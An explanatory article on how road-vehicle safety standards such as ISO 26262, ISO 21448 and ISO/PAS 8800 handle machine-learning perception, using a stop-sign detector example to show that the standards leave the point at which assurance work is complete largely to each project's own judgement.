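# Assuring machine-learning functions in road vehicles when safety standards set no clear stopping point

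## How road-vehicle safety standards work and why machine learning strains them

Automated vehicles rely on machine learning for much of their perception. A pedestrian detector, for example, is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and returns the positions of the people in them. Its developers train it on labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a person looks like. They can keep improving it indefinitely by adding pictures, such as children in the rain or cyclists at dusk, and by training and testing it again. But they can never show that it will be right in every new combination of light, weather, clothing and street, so somebody has to decide when it is good enough to go into a car. Safety assurance means producing and judging the evidence for that decision, and the main engineering standards for it set no clear point at which the work is done.

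### Risk, and what "safe" means

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in a narrow sense. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that does not brake for a person in its lane. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a very rare fatal collision can carry as much risk as a frequent minor one. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers apply safety measures, and it is never zero for a vehicle that moves among people.

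Safety therefore has to allow for some risk, and the automotive standards define it as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable by society's standards in the given context. A carmaker can use tests to estimate how often the detector misses someone, but deciding how often is too often requires a social judgement.

### ISO 26262 and the V-model

The oldest of the relevant standards is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It covers functional safety, meaning protection against malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the volume that defines the terms, describes two kinds of failure. Hardware can fail at random, as when a memory chip stops working after six years. Systematic failures come from mistakes in development,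 as when every car of a series has the same programming error.

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 start with a hazard analysis. They take a possible malfunction, place it in a driving situation and rate the result in three respects:

- severity, from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones);
- exposure, from E1 to E4, for how often vehicles are in that driving situation;
- controllability, from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

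A lookup table turns the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). The levels in the table match the sum of the ratings, so a total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary good practice is enough. Power steering that could turn the wheels by itself at motorway speed would score 3, 4 and 3, which gives ASIL D.

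An ASIL determines which ISO 26262 requirements apply to the developers, and therefore how much care they must take. Exposure refers to the likelihood of the driving situation, not of the malfunction, so an ASIL is not a failure rate that anyone could check on the road. The standard does, however, set numerical targets for random hardware failures.

Development follows a set order called the V-model. On the left arm of the V, engineers break the requirements for the whole vehicle into requirements for systems, and then for individual pieces of hardware and software. They build the pieces at the bottom. On the right arm, they assemble the pieces and test each level against the requirements written at the same level on the left. For conventional software, the work has a natural end, at least in principle, when every requirement has a test, every test has passed, and the team has corrected every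 error it knows of.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

All of this assumes that somebody has written down what the system should do, and that a system that did exactly that would be safe. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how these assumptions fail. BMW used the framework for its first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

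Their first example is potholes. An ISO 26262 analysis begins from an "item definition", a description of the function under study. If that description leaves out the need to adapt speed to a bad road surface, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned. The analysis then produces no safety requirement about potholes, and nobody builds a mechanism to deal with them.

The other example does have a written requirement. The system shall detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m in the distance along the road. According to the BMW paper, no current perception system can do this "with probability 1". Intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate the requirement. Engineers can improve the system, but they can never be certain how it will handle the next new combination of environmental factors. ISO 26262 works on the principle that a team resolves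 each error it identifies, but for a pedestrian detector this process never ends, because new test drives reveal different misses after the team has fixed the earlier ones.

Both examples are functional insufficiencies rather than faults. The system works as built, but what its makers specified or achieved is not good enough. A camera blinded by a low sun, for example, may still match its data sheet. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that such insufficiencies cause. It leaves faults, in which a part or program departs from its design, to ISO 26262. The SOTIF definition covers insufficiencies of specification, like the missing potholes, and insufficiencies of performance, like the missed pedestrian.

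Werling and his co-authors dislike the split between faults and performance insufficiencies. They point out that specialists outside the car industry treat a sensor's insufficiency as a matter of functional safety, and that two separate frameworks force a company to keep two sets of documents consistent. Their complaint is fair for highly automated cars, where much of the development work is the same under both standards. The distinction still matters for deciding when to stop, because engineers can remove a known fault but can often only make a performance insufficiency rarer.

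### Why a learned function has no complete specification

The 50 m requirement is incomplete because it does not define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, which are what the software receives. Nobody can write such a definition, because it would have to list every pattern a pedestrian can produce, including a person under an umbrella, in a wheelchair, in a carnival costume or half hidden by a van. Developers therefore use machine learning and supply examples instead of a definition. For inputs unlike those examples, the network's behaviour is whatever its training happened to produce.

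In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) describe assurance as ordinarily stating requirements and assumptions, then verifying that the system works correctly under them. But in a learned system, many of the assumptions are implicit in the network's architecture and training data, and the assumptions about where the system may operate are implicit in the test data. If the test set has no snow, a good score is evidence only about roads without snow, even if nobody wrote that limit down.

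Engineers also cannot make up for the missing specification by examining the finished network. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) explains that most learned models are too opaque for inspection or formal methods to determine whether they meet their safety requirements. When the evidence falls short, or suitable data are hard to find, the team may have to return to an earlier stage of the V and change the requirements, for instance by restricting the conditions in which the system may operate, and then repeat the later stages.

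Their own case is milder, a network that estimates the charge left in a car battery. Part of the solution is what engineers call a safety cage, a simple monitor without machine learning that reads voltage and temperature and can block an output that might let the battery overheat. The monitor makes safety depend less on the network, but only to the extent that it can catch the network's failures. This is much harder for the pedestrian detector. A thermometer can reveal an overheating battery, but detecting a pedestrian the network has missed takes another perception system, which has insufficiencies of its own.

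*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) nevertheless applies the ISO 26262 hazard analysis to such a network. In one of the hazards it identifies, the network fails to detect objects in conditions it has not encountered before and the car collides with them, possibly fatally. The resulting safety goal is reliable detection and classification in diverse and "previously unseen driving scenarios". This goal is sensible, but no finite set of tests can confirm that the network meets it. The paper also notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the two standards to artificial intelligence.

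### What changes when the driver stops watching

Carmakers have nevertheless sold imperfect perception systems for years, which was reasonable because a human was watching the road. SAE International, an engineering association, defines levels of driving automation that describe how much a system depends on that human.

| Level | Who does the driving | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human | The human |
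| 1 | The human, while the system either steers or controls speed | The human, at once |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the human supervises | The human, at once |
| 3 | The system, within set conditions | The human, after a request to take over |
| 4 | The system, within set conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, in all conditions | The system |

The important division is between levels 2 and 3. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses the term "automated driving system" (ADS) only for levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. The lower levels are driver assistance. The set conditions in the table, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed, are the system's operational design domain (ODD).

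Werling and colleagues use a lane-keeping assistant to show what the supervising driver contributes. Extreme steering torque could throw the car out of its lane even with the driver's hands firmly on the wheel, so that hazard gets ASIL D. The engineers address it by capping the torque, which requires no cameras or machine learning. The driver can probably correct a gentle drift out of the lane within that cap, so this hazard usually rates QM, and ISO 26262 adds no further requirements. Under ISO 21448, the company then sets an acceptable rate for the remaining drifts, such as one failure to keep the lane in every 1,000 hours, and shows by field tests that the car achieves it. The learned component can be mediocre because the cap prevents the violent failures and the driver handles the mild ones.

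At level 3 this division of labour no longer works. A driver who is allowed to read cannot correct a drift in the second before it becomes dangerous, and is even less able to react to a pedestrian the system has missed. In the ISO 26262 ratings, controllability moves from C1 towards C3, which by itself can raise a hazard's integrity level from B to D. Safety now depends almost entirely on the components that detect a dangerous situation and react to it, and of these, perception is the one that nobody can guarantee to be perfect.

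This relief applies to Level 2 only while the driver is paying attention. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes a driver looking at a phone because the car seems to manage on its own.

### Voluntary standards and binding rules

Companies follow ISO standards voluntarily, because the standards are not law in themselves. ISO's members are national standards bodies, and ISO publishes a standard if at least 75% of the members voting approve it. Governments set the binding rules, using two different systems.

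Under type approval, used in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, a public authority examines a type of vehicle and approves it before the maker may sell it. Countries that have joined a 1958 United Nations agreement can recognise one another's approvals. The United States relies on self-certification. Under *Certification of compliance* (United States Code, 2020), the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle complies with the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which are legally binding, and it may not do so if reasonable care would have shown the certificate to be false. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, runs its own compliance tests. According to NHTSA (2020), those tests are governed by the procedures in the federal standards, and manufacturers need not design their vehicles so that the agency can perform the tests. An American carmaker therefore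 decides when a new model is ready for sale and is held responsible for that decision afterwards.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving. Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They must also run an audited safety management system and monitor the vehicles after deployment. The rules come in two versions, one for type approval and one for self-certification. The type-approval version is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries of the 1958 agreement six months to object to it, and it fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

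The new rules do not give carmakers a clear stopping point. When the drafts came before the forum in March, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise contrasts the global version's reliance on a structured argument with a single "bright-line performance metric". China's delegate said, however, that the country's own regulation would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

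### Three meanings of "stop"

When engineers ask how they will know they can stop, they can mean different decisions. They may mean ending design iteration, when the team freezes a version of the detector and stops trying to improve it. They may mean ending testing, because the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion. Or they may mean release, when someone with the authority accepts the residual risk and lets the car go on sale.

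The decisions to stop testing, freeze the design and approve release need not coincide, and a rule that settles one can leave the others open. A team may end a test campaign after a week because the detector plainly fails at dusk, and return to design. It may freeze a design with known weaknesses because further training no longer helps, then get approval to release it for daylight only. A detector may also pass every test in the plan and still not be approved for the road, because the approval authority considers the plan inadequate.

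Monitoring, by contrast, has no stopping rule while the vehicles are in use, because the manufacturer has to keep collecting and evaluating field data throughout that time.

Engineers and regulators have tried four ways to set the stopping point that safety standards lack. The most traditional is to fix the requirements and tests in advance and treat a system as ready when it passes all of them. The second is statistical and includes BMW's framework. A system is released once its estimated rate of harm is low enough and the estimate is certain enough. Advocates of the third, the safety case, want the manufacturer to present a structured argument, with evidence, for independent assessors to accept or reject. The fourth treats release as the start of assurance. The manufacturer begins with a limited deployment, then widens, corrects or withdraws it as data come in from the road.

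## What SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 require, and where they leave the end point open

All four approaches respond to ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers who follow these standards know which analyses to carry out, which tests to plan and which records to keep. But neither standard sets a number of test kilometres, a permitted rate of missed pedestrians or any other figure at which the work is complete.

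ISO (2022) describes ISO 21448 as "a general argument framework and guidance". The standard applies to functions that need accurate information about the car's surroundings from complex sensors and software, from driver assistance (level 1) to full automation (level 5). It does not cover airbags or stability control, because engineers already have well-trusted ways of testing them.

### From an insufficiency to an accident

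The standard uses a causal model of harm. A functional insufficiency can exist in a system for years without harming anyone. It becomes dangerous when a triggering condition, a particular circumstance in the traffic or weather, activates it. In one of ISO's examples, a car is on a motorway when its automatic emergency braking software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car, and the hazardous behaviour is sudden braking on a clear road. Harm follows only if another condition is also present, such as a lorry too close behind to stop in time.

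Another example is a level 2 motorway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. A weakness in the car's perception sends it off its path in certain conditions, and the driver camera fails to register that the driver has looked away in certain other conditions. An accident happens only if both conditions occur at the same moment while the driver is inattentive. Engineers who study each component separately might find each weakness tolerable, so they also have to consider combinations. If each component has 100 triggering conditions, there are 10,000 pairs to consider.

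### Known and unknown scenarios

A scenario is a short sequence of traffic scenes, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van while a car approaches at 40 km/h. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car brakes for a pedestrian at noon, and tests have confirmed it | Area 2: the camera loses a pedestrian against a low sun, and the team knows it |
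| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered the situation, but the car would cope | Area 3: nobody has considered the situation, and the car would fail |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can work on area 2 directly because they know which scenarios it contains. They can deliberately shrink area 3 only by finding scenarios in it. Suppose a test driver encounters a man carrying a mattress across the road, and the detector misses him. That scenario has moved from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. The team still has to infer how many scenarios remain in area 3, because it can't count the ones it hasn't found.

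### The route through ISO 21448

The work begins in clause 5, where the team describes the function, its sensors and their limits. For the pedestrian detector, the description would include the speed range, the light in which the camera works and what the car does when the camera is dazzled. The team cannot prove the description is complete. When somebody later notices a gap, as with BMW's potholes, the team fills it.

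Under clause 6, engineers identify hazards, evaluate their risk and write down acceptance criteria for the residual risk. This is the earliest point at which a hazard can drop out of the process, if its risk is already reasonable. For the others, ISO's definition of an acceptance criterion allows very different choices. A team may take a rate from traffic statistics. ISO gives the example "one accident per X km", and each project has to choose its own value for X. A team may instead commit to reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means stopping when further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. It may also compare the hazard with something drivers already handle. For example, an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping assistant might be acceptable if it disturbs the car's path no more than a gust of side wind would.

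In clause 7, engineers search for weaknesses and the conditions that expose them. They examine the planning software, the sensors and actuators, and the ways people might foreseeably misuse the function, then estimate whether the system's response to each triggering condition is acceptable. If a response is unacceptable, they use the remedies in clause 8. They can modify the system, perhaps by adding a radar that a low sun does not affect. They can also restrict the function to daylight or lower speeds, hand control back to the driver, or make misuse more difficult. Any of these changes alters the description of the function, so they update it and repeat the analysis. They leave this inner loop when they judge every response acceptable, but that judgement covers only the conditions somebody thought of.

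Under clause 9, the team plans its tests and sets validation targets. A validation target is a result that the team can observe before release, such as ISO's example of an endurance run of "Y" hours without hazardous behaviour. Meeting the target does not prove that the car meets the acceptance criterion, which concerns the risk on public roads. A car that behaves dangerously once every 50 hours on average still has about a 14% chance of completing a 100-hour run without an incident. ISO therefore defines validation as assurance, from examination and tests, that the car will meet the acceptance criteria "with a sufficient level of confidence", but the definition gives no percentage. An annex shows how a team might turn a tolerable rate into a length of test driving, but the team still has to choose the rate and the confidence.

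Next, under clause 10, engineers test sensing, planning and actuation separately, then the whole system, and evaluate the residual risk from the known hazardous scenarios. The introduction to the standard gives test cases with "a high coverage of relevant scenarios" as an example of good practice. Coverage is always measured against a list or grid that the engineers have drawn up. If they test pedestrians at three distances and in four kinds of light, they can cover all 12 combinations and still have no information about a pedestrian lying in the road. Someone also has to decide which scenarios are relevant, and leaving out a difficult one raises the coverage.

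Clause 11 deals with unknown scenarios, which engineers cannot list in advance. They drive for long periods on public roads, or run simulations with randomly varied traffic, and watch for surprises. They can stop when they judge the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios low enough. This stopping point is the hardest to justify, because the evidence consists largely of things that did not happen during the test.

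Clause 12 brings the results together and ends in a recommendation on release. In ISO's 2021 draft, the clause was titled "Criteria for SOTIF release". In the published edition it is "Evaluation of the achievement of the SOTIF", with "Recommendation for SOTIF release" as its last step before the paperwork. The new title is more accurate, because the process consists of people weighing evidence and then making a recommendation to whoever has the authority to release the car.

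Clause 13, which the standard's 2019 predecessor did not have, requires the manufacturer to monitor cars on the road for SOTIF problems and to evaluate and resolve any it finds. When a problem is serious, the engineers go back to the analysis.

ISO's bibliography lists a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright on conservative stopping rules for testing safety-critical software. But a statistical rule of that kind requires an acceptable failure rate and a confidence level, and ISO leaves both to the project.

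### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 applies to both learned and conventional software, while ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specific to artificial intelligence. ISO can issue a publicly available specification, or PAS, before a full international standard is ready. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for the system's functional insufficiencies.

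ISO/PAS 8800 covers more than perception. An engine controller that uses AI to improve performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not under ISO 21448, since it does not have to interpret the car's surroundings. The specification also applies when AI is used as a safety mechanism, for instance when one network checks another's output. It focuses on machine learning in general terms, and ISO's scope statement gives deep neural networks as an example of a method whose details it does not cover.

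One new element is a causal model of AI errors, which connects an error to its root causes and to its effect on safety. Suppose the training pictures include very few people in wheelchairs, so the network learns a poor representation of them. One evening it fails to detect a wheelchair user at a crossing, and the car does not brake. Engineers can set a requirement at each link in this chain, such as a minimum number of wheelchair users in the training data, a limit on the miss rate for them, and a second sensor to catch what the camera misses. Confirming the chain is much harder than drawing it because the network is opaque, so the team adds pictures, retrains the network and tests whether the misses have become rarer.

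The specification organises this work into an AI safety lifecycle. Engineers receive safety requirements from the people responsible for the whole vehicle and refine them into requirements that a learned component can be trained and tested against. They select a model type and architecture, collect data, train the model, verify it, and analyse the remaining errors. The data have their own lifecycle of requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance, because a gap in the data can do the same damage as a mistake in conventional code. Engineers may return to an earlier stage because of what they learn in a later one.

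Richard Hawkins, a specialist in safety cases at the University of York, lists many of the detailed requirements in a guide for BSI, the British standards body. As Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, sets them out, the team must do the following, among other things:

- justify that its refined requirements are "reasonable" as a way of meeting the vehicle's safety requirements;
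- define "sufficient" measures to make the AI component meet them;
- give every test case of an AI component pass/fail criteria;
- "adequately" verify the requirements across the component's specified range of inputs;
- report any requirement that the system fails to meet, or meets for only some inputs, to the people responsible for the whole vehicle.

Pass/fail criteria are therefore compulsory, but the team writes them. An auditor can check that a criterion exists and that the component met it. Whether the criterion was strict enough depends on the team's justification, which somebody has to accept wherever the words "reasonable", "sufficient" and "adequately" appear. The duty to report partial failures is useful because it can limit further training. A detector that fails only in heavy fog need not be trained endlessly if the vehicle's designers can keep the function switched off in those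 conditions.

All of this goes into an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that concerns the AI system. Clause 8.6 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments in it. An assurance argument needs both. If a detector misses 12 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, the miss rate is exactly 0.12% for those pictures. To apply that figure to the road, the team must also argue that the pictures resemble what the camera will encounter, that the labels are right and that nobody tuned the network to the test. None of those arguments can be measured on the same scale as the miss rate, so a reader cannot add up the evidence and compare the total with a threshold.

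An annex to the draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 includes a partial remedy called assurance claim points. These are marked places in the argument where the team must give separate reasons for trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. They make doubtful steps easier to find, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the reasons are good enough.

Clause 14 covers what happens after release. The manufacturer plans what to observe, collects field data, evaluates the risk and periodically re-examines the assurance argument. It may also retrain the model and put the new version through validation and approval.

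ISO/PAS 8800 states in its introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, because AI applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for building an argument specific to each project.

These are sound reasons not to apply one set of numbers to every AI system in a car. A single permitted error rate for engine controllers and pedestrian detectors would make no sense, and a figure based on the networks of 2024 might soon be too lenient. But these reasons have much less bearing on whether a committee could set a threshold for a narrow task, such as recognising stop signs.

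### A stop-sign detector, step by step

Hawkins uses that task to show how the specification works. The example follows a network that finds traffic signs in camera images and passes them to the software that decides how to drive. It covers a single pass through the lifecycle and only some of the requirements, and Hawkins does not present the detector as ready for sale. The example is useful here because it contains real thresholds, and we can ask where each one came from and what would show that it is enough.

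The example begins with an analysis of the whole vehicle, which establishes how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles of driving. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car is expected to pass in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins does not state the permitted number of misses, although every later figure ought to depend on it.

He attributes it to an analysis in line with ISO 26262. That standard is a slightly odd source, because integrity levels are not failure rates and a sign missed without any fault falls under ISO 21448. An acceptance criterion under clause 6 of ISO 21448 would be a more natural starting point, though a team using it would again have to choose the value of X.

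From this unstated number, and from assumptions about the rest of the car, come three safety requirements for the network:

- it detects stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m;
- where there is no stop sign, it refrains from reporting one in more than 99% of frames;
- it places each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

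The 80 m figure depends on how fast the car may be going and how well it brakes on a bad surface. Hawkins names these factors without giving values. At 50 km/h, a car braking gently at 2 metres per second squared stops in about 48 m, so 80 m leaves time for several images and a decision. At 80 km/h, the same braking takes about 123 m. The requirement could therefore be generous in a town but inadequate on a country road, so judging it requires knowing the operational design domain.

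The 95% figure has a subtler problem, because it averages frames over all signs and the network's misses tend to cluster. A sign behind a branch, for example, may be invisible during the entire approach. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces about 170 while a car covers 80 m at 50 km/h, so missing the sign in 5% of them would hardly matter if the misses were scattered at random. But a network that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also averages 95%. With that network, a car that passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles would miss five of them completely. To show that 95% suffices, the team would need data on how misses cluster within a single approach, which the frame average doesn't provide.

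The limit on false detections needs similar care. At 30 frames a second, an error in 1% of frames means a falsely detected stop sign about every three seconds. The decision software has to filter these out by waiting until several frames show the same sign, as Hawkins's design allows. This filter works well against errors that appear at random in individual frames, but poorly against an advertising board that looks like a stop sign from every angle.

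### From safety requirements to a score

Developers cannot conveniently train a network against three separate requirements, so Hawkins combines them into a single requirement that the network achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

This score takes some explaining. The network attaches a confidence to every sign it reports, and engineers choose how much confidence to demand. If they demand less, the network finds more of the real signs, so its recall goes up. It usually also reports more false ones, so its precision, the share of reports that are correct, goes down. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

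AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r. A perfect detector scores 1. The "mean" is taken over classes of sign. A report counts as correct only if the network's box overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

A score of 0.90 does not guarantee the 95% detection rate in the first safety requirement. A network could find 90% of the stop signs in the test images with no false reports, yet miss the rest however low the engineers set the confidence threshold. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and 0 beyond, so the area under the precision-recall curve would be exactly 0.90. The network would pass the test on the score even though it fails the requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames.

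Hawkins says the team must justify that the chosen score satisfies all three safety requirements, and must relate the overlap of boxes in an image to the 1.2 m on the road. His example does not carry out that calculation. In his account, the 0.90 represents an acceptable trade-off between the three requirements, but somebody has to decide what is acceptable. A more cautious team could use the combined score to compare networks and test the three requirements separately before release.

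### Data that stand for British roads

The network must keep its score of 0.90 across four settings each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, how much of the sign is covered and how damaged it is. From this, Hawkins derives five example requirements for the data. The images should resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs in use on British roads, with boxes that enclose the whole sign. The dataset should contain the same number of samples of each sign and include every viable combination of conditions.

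The roughly 52,000 images came from Germany and cover 43 classes of sign. The team in the example checks them against each requirement. The camera was different, but had comparable performance and the same resolution. Staff remove the signs that do not apply in Britain. They are trained to draw the boxes, and their work is checked by random sampling. To even out the numbers, the team combines rare warning signs about particular animals into a single class and uses only some of the many speed-limit signs.

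These steps are sensible, but each includes a decision about what is close enough. Comparable cameras and matching resolution do not establish that the pictures are representative. Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, so most signs stand on the opposite side of the road, and removing foreign signs does not correct for that. The team meets the requirement for equal numbers of each sign partly by merging signs that the requirement had treated separately, so even this requirement is not simple for an auditor to check.

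Completeness is the hardest of the five. The listed conditions produce 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes, the total is 74,304, more than the number of images. Some combinations cannot occur and merging classes reduces the total, but many of those that remain would have one example or none. In Hawkins's example, there are too few images of heavy rain. The team fills gaps with artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and inspects a random sample. The network's performance in heavy rain then depends on how closely the artificial rain resembles real rain, which the team could establish only with more photographs of real rain.

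### Choosing and verifying the network

The developers start from a network that already worked in an autonomous truck, which saves much of the training effort. They train many candidates and set aside 20% of the images to test them. Among the networks that meet the score and robustness requirements, they choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. To do this, they have to weigh the danger of driving past a stop sign against the danger of braking for nothing in front of other traffic, and no property of the network settles that choice.

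Picking the best of many candidates also tends to overestimate its performance, because some of its advantage on those particular images is luck. This is a good reason for the next step, in which people who took no part in development assemble a separate verification set. They add images at the extremes of the range and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

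Fog is the main concern for the camera in the example. Hawkins aims for the network to be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The engineers add increasingly strong artificial haze to the images to find where the network falls below its required score. The selected network keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze value of 0.5.

This result measures what the network can do, and it becomes a limit only when someone relates it to road conditions. The value of 0.5 is a setting in an image-processing method. Drivers and weather services describe fog by visibility in metres, and the example includes no conversion between the two. It also does not measure how well people spot stop signs in the same haze, so the network cannot yet be compared with a competent driver. It is also unclear whether 0.5 counts as low, medium or high fog under the robustness requirement.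 The team could address these gaps by photographing signs in real fog of known density and showing the same pictures to drivers.

Hawkins suggests that if the network proved too weak in dense fog, the team might add data, change the design or renegotiate the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. Renegotiating the requirement could end the iteration quickly, but the car would then have to recognise when the fog has become too thick, which is another perception task with its own errors and threshold.

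### Who breaks down the vehicle's risk

Most of the numbers in the stop-sign example depend on the permitted misses per 1,000 miles. Werling and colleagues at BMW object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already set such targets by breaking down the risk of the whole vehicle among its components. Their description is accurate. ISO openly places hazard analysis and risk analysis outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and assigns them to vehicle-level engineering under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards.

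The breakdown is difficult because a component's target depends on everything around the component. A simplified calculation for the stop-sign detector, with invented figures, shows how much. The rate of collisions from missed signs is

collisions per hour = signs per hour × probability of missing a sign × probability that a miss ends in a collision

Suppose society will accept one such collision in 10 million hours, the car passes two stop signs an hour, and one miss in 100 ends in a collision because another vehicle is crossing. The car may then miss one sign in 200,000, which is an extremely demanding target for a camera. If a digital map also contains the signs and catches 99 of every 100 that the camera misses, the camera's target relaxes to one sign in 2,000.

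The network's task is a hundred times easier because its target assumes that the map catches 99 in 100 of the camera's misses. The network's developers cannot check that assumption with their images. A temporary stop sign at roadworks may be missing from the map and also be dirty, low on the ground and half behind a barrier, so that the map and the camera fail together. If such cases are common, the map catches far fewer of the camera's misses and the relaxed target is too lenient. The developers could then meet the target, document every step of ISO/PAS 8800 and still deliver a component that leaves the car too dangerous.

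This makes the BMW objection more serious than a complaint about a missing chapter. A component team can stop when it reaches its target, but the target is only as good as the calculation that produced it. The people who do that calculation work at vehicle level, where they must again choose and justify the acceptable rate of harm themselves.

### ISO/TS 5083 and the revisions under way

The newer ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, comes closer to filling the gap for automated driving. This technical specification, published in April 2025, covers the safety of complete automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. Under it, a project defines its risk acceptance criteria, derives safety requirements from them, designs and validates the system, and monitors it in operation. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, connecting the two documents at the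 level where the stop-sign example begins.

ISO/TS 5083 also contains sample solutions, including a quantitative risk acceptance criterion, a way to classify incidents and connect them to such a criterion, and validation by computing collision rates. Manufacturers can use these to see how they could get from tolerable harm to a requirement on the system. But the samples are in informative annexes, so manufacturers can follow the specification without using them. The specification also exempts systems that were in operation or under development before its publication. And because it covers only levels 3 and 4, the developers of a stop-sign detector for a supervised level 2 car have to derive requirements from tolerable harm without it.

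ISO is now revising all three documents. It marked the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, and the study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026. The ISO entry for that draft has the same scope statement as the current edition, including the phrase about a general argument framework and guidance, so the new edition looks unlikely to set fixed thresholds. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, seven months after publishing it.

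The plans for ISO/PAS 8800 are more ambitious. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and abandoned an earlier proposal to replace it with another specification in two parts. On 7 October 2026, ISO instead registered two projects for full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts. *Part 2* will contain the general requirements and the lifecycle, and its drafters intend it to apply to any AI technology and any application.

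Requirements that general can hardly include a miss rate for stop signs. However, the scope of Part 2 also provides for later parts with examples of applications and more detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. A part devoted to one method or task could be much more specific than ISO/PAS 8800, which would answer the drafters' objection about the wide range of AI systems, but the scope does not commit them to including numbers.

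## The case for fixed requirements and pass/fail tests

Regulators could specify in a rule how much assurance is enough. The team in Hawkins's stop-sign example chose its own pass mark, a score of 0.90, and then had to persuade somebody that it was high enough. Under a prescriptive standard, a public body chooses both the test and the pass mark, and the team can stop when its car passes.

A pass/fail rule is easy to enforce, because a car that hits the test dummy fails however good its maker's explanation is. Every maker faces the same test, so buyers and regulators can compare the results. Rule makers also decide once, in public and after hearing objections, how much risk is tolerable, whereas under ISO 21448 each project decides for itself. The test also works on opaque software, because people can see whether the car stopped in time without understanding its neural network.

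### The fixed numbers in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 comes closest to this model in its treatment of random hardware failures. For a function rated ASIL D, the target is less than one failure per hundred million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, according to *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs*. This figure is an average, which Sakurai (2017), in *Generalized Formula for the Calculation of a Probabilistic Metric*, derives by dividing the probability that a hardware failure will violate a safety goal during the vehicle's life by the length of that life. A fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year could meet the target and still have almost four such failures a year.

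Engineers must also meet targets for fault coverage, which is the share of hardware faults that the system detects or tolerates, weighted by how likely each fault is. For ASIL D, the system must cover 99% of the single faults that could be dangerous on their own. The targets are lower for latent faults, which stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. According to the engineering notes *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, these targets are 60% for ASIL B, 80% for C and 90% for D.

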